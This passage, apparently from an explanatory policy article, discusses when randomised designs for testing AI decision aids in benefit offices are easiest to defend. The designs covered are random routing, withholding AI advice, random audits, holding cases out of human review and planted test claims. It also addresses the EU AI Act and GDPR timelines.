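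Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the requirements for systems like these apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so an office's deadline depends on the outcome of that proposal. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### When each design is easiest to defend

Random routing is easiest to defend where assignment is already arbitrary and every reviewer in the draw is qualified. An office that replaces a rota with a lottery takes nothing away from claimants, and if it also rereads refusals by unusually strict reviewers, some claimants will be better off.

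Randomly withholding an AI's advice is easiest to justify when the AI is new or has just changed a great deal, because experts still disagree about whether it helps and reviewers are used to working without it. The case is stronger if a second person checks disagreements before anyone loses money. It is weakest when the AI has already proved useful in cases where mistakes can't be undone. An office using such a tool can first learn a good deal from old files.

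When an office audits some cases at random instead of letting an AI choose them, as in the UK welfare department's check on requests its model rated low risk, the people picked get an additional human review. This review causes them some delay and intrusion, so the office should keep it short and avoid picking the same person repeatedly.

Holding cases out of human review is much harder to justify, but an office can avoid the worst version, in which an unchecked AI refuses people. In the earlier benefits example, the only overrides that the office couldn't judge were refusals of claims that the AI would have paid. It can judge them by paying some of those claims, so it never needs to let the AI refuse anybody. It should promise not to demand the money back from honest claimants who turn out to be ineligible, or its experiment could leave them in debt. It would still need legal authority,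 because a decision that overrides the reviewer at random is probably solely automated even when it favors the claimant.

If the office invents the whole claim, a planted test case affects real claimants only through the time it takes. Such tests are easiest to defend when staff know that they exist and have helped to decide how managers may use the results. Attaching deliberately wrong advice to a real person's claim is riskier, because that person loses their benefit if the reviewer misses the mistake and the office fails to intercept the decision.
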